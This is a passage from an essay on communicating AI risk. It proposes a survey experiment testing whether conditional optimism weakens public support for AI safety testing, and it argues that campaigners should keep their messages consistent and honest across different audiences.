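The supporter of a pause would object that the promise leaves out the danger. She would agree with the warning about the danger but consider testing far too weak a response. She would probably like the conditional version less than the warning, because it suggests that a company may go ahead once the testers are satisfied. The last sentence might win back some of her approval, since many people who want a pause are happy for scientists to keep using existing systems.

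If these predictions are right, the conditional version will gain the most support among conservatives and lose some among people who are already worried. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of the three versions, an unrelated text, or a version that states the promise and the warning side by side without linking them. Comparing this last version with the conditional one would show whether tying hope to a condition has any effect beyond mentioning both.

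The researchers would ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the speaker, and whether they support the tests. They should also ask, "Does this speaker want AI developed faster, more slowly or at the same speed?", since that inference makes optimism look like support for acceleration. A day later, participants could retell the message in their own words for a new group of readers. The researchers would then count how many participants leave out the condition, to measure how easily it gets lost.

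The study would have to be large, because a small one would probably find no significant difference between the warning and the conditional version even if hope did do harm. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 4 percentage points in support for testing, researchers would need roughly 1,900 people per version, assuming that there is no real loss and that about half of people support the tests. They would need as many again for each party they want to study separately. Even then, the sample would contain too few accelerationists to analyse. Researchers would have to recruit them separately, for instance through start-up networks, and could not assume that those who agreed to take part were typical.

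### Honesty towards several audiences

Campaigners who write different versions of a message for different audiences should expect every audience to see every version. In 2012, the presidential candidate Mitt Romney privately told donors that 47% of voters depended on the government and would never support him. A bartender at the event secretly recorded him, and his opponents used the remark against him for the rest of the campaign. An organisation that tells conservatives it wants only a few narrow tests, but tells its donors it wants to stop AI, would give its opponents similar material to use against it.

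Speakers can check their messages by asking whether they could read all the versions aloud in one room. They can stress cybersecurity to business owners and chatbots to parents, if both are real concerns, because neither version contradicts the other. Buterin passes this check unusually well because his first essay contains all his versions, and anyone can read them. In it, he tells effective accelerationists, effective altruists, libertarians and others in turn how d/acc fits what they already believe.

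Adapting a message to an audience's values is harder to do honestly than adapting its topic. Someone who doesn't care about tradition can truthfully tell a traditional audience, "If you value tradition, here is a reason to worry about AI," but would be lying if they said, "As someone who values tradition." Persuaders seem to feel some discomfort about reframing a message even when they do it honestly. When researchers asked American liberals to choose an environmental message for conservatives, most chose one based on conservative values because they thought it would work, but people generally felt more integrity about the message that wasn't reframed.

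Speakers must also not understate their own estimate of the danger. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and tells a nervous audience that AI "brings challenges as well as opportunities". The sentence is true, but nobody who hears it would guess 20%, because listeners assume that a speaker who knows of something much worse would mention it. The researcher can leave out the number in a talk about children's chatbots, but if someone asks how bad things could get, the answer has to include extinction. Jacob Coxon describes executives who express fear in private and tone it down for the press, which would violate this rule.

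The same rule applies to hope. A speaker who thinks no known method could control a superintelligence can't honestly say that testing will make it safe, even if that message scores well in a focus group. They can still express hope that existing systems will help find medicines, or that governments will agree to stop in time. They also can't use FrameWorks's reassuring definition unless they add a sentence about what an unconscious program might do.

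Honesty weakens a message less than campaigners may fear. In a 2002 paper, O'Keefe examined whether good conduct in argument makes people less persuasive. He found that speakers were generally slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion explicitly, named their sources, spelled out their reasoning and answered objections. He didn't claim that dishonest methods never work, and his experiments rarely followed people for long enough to see what happens when an audience discovers the dishonesty.
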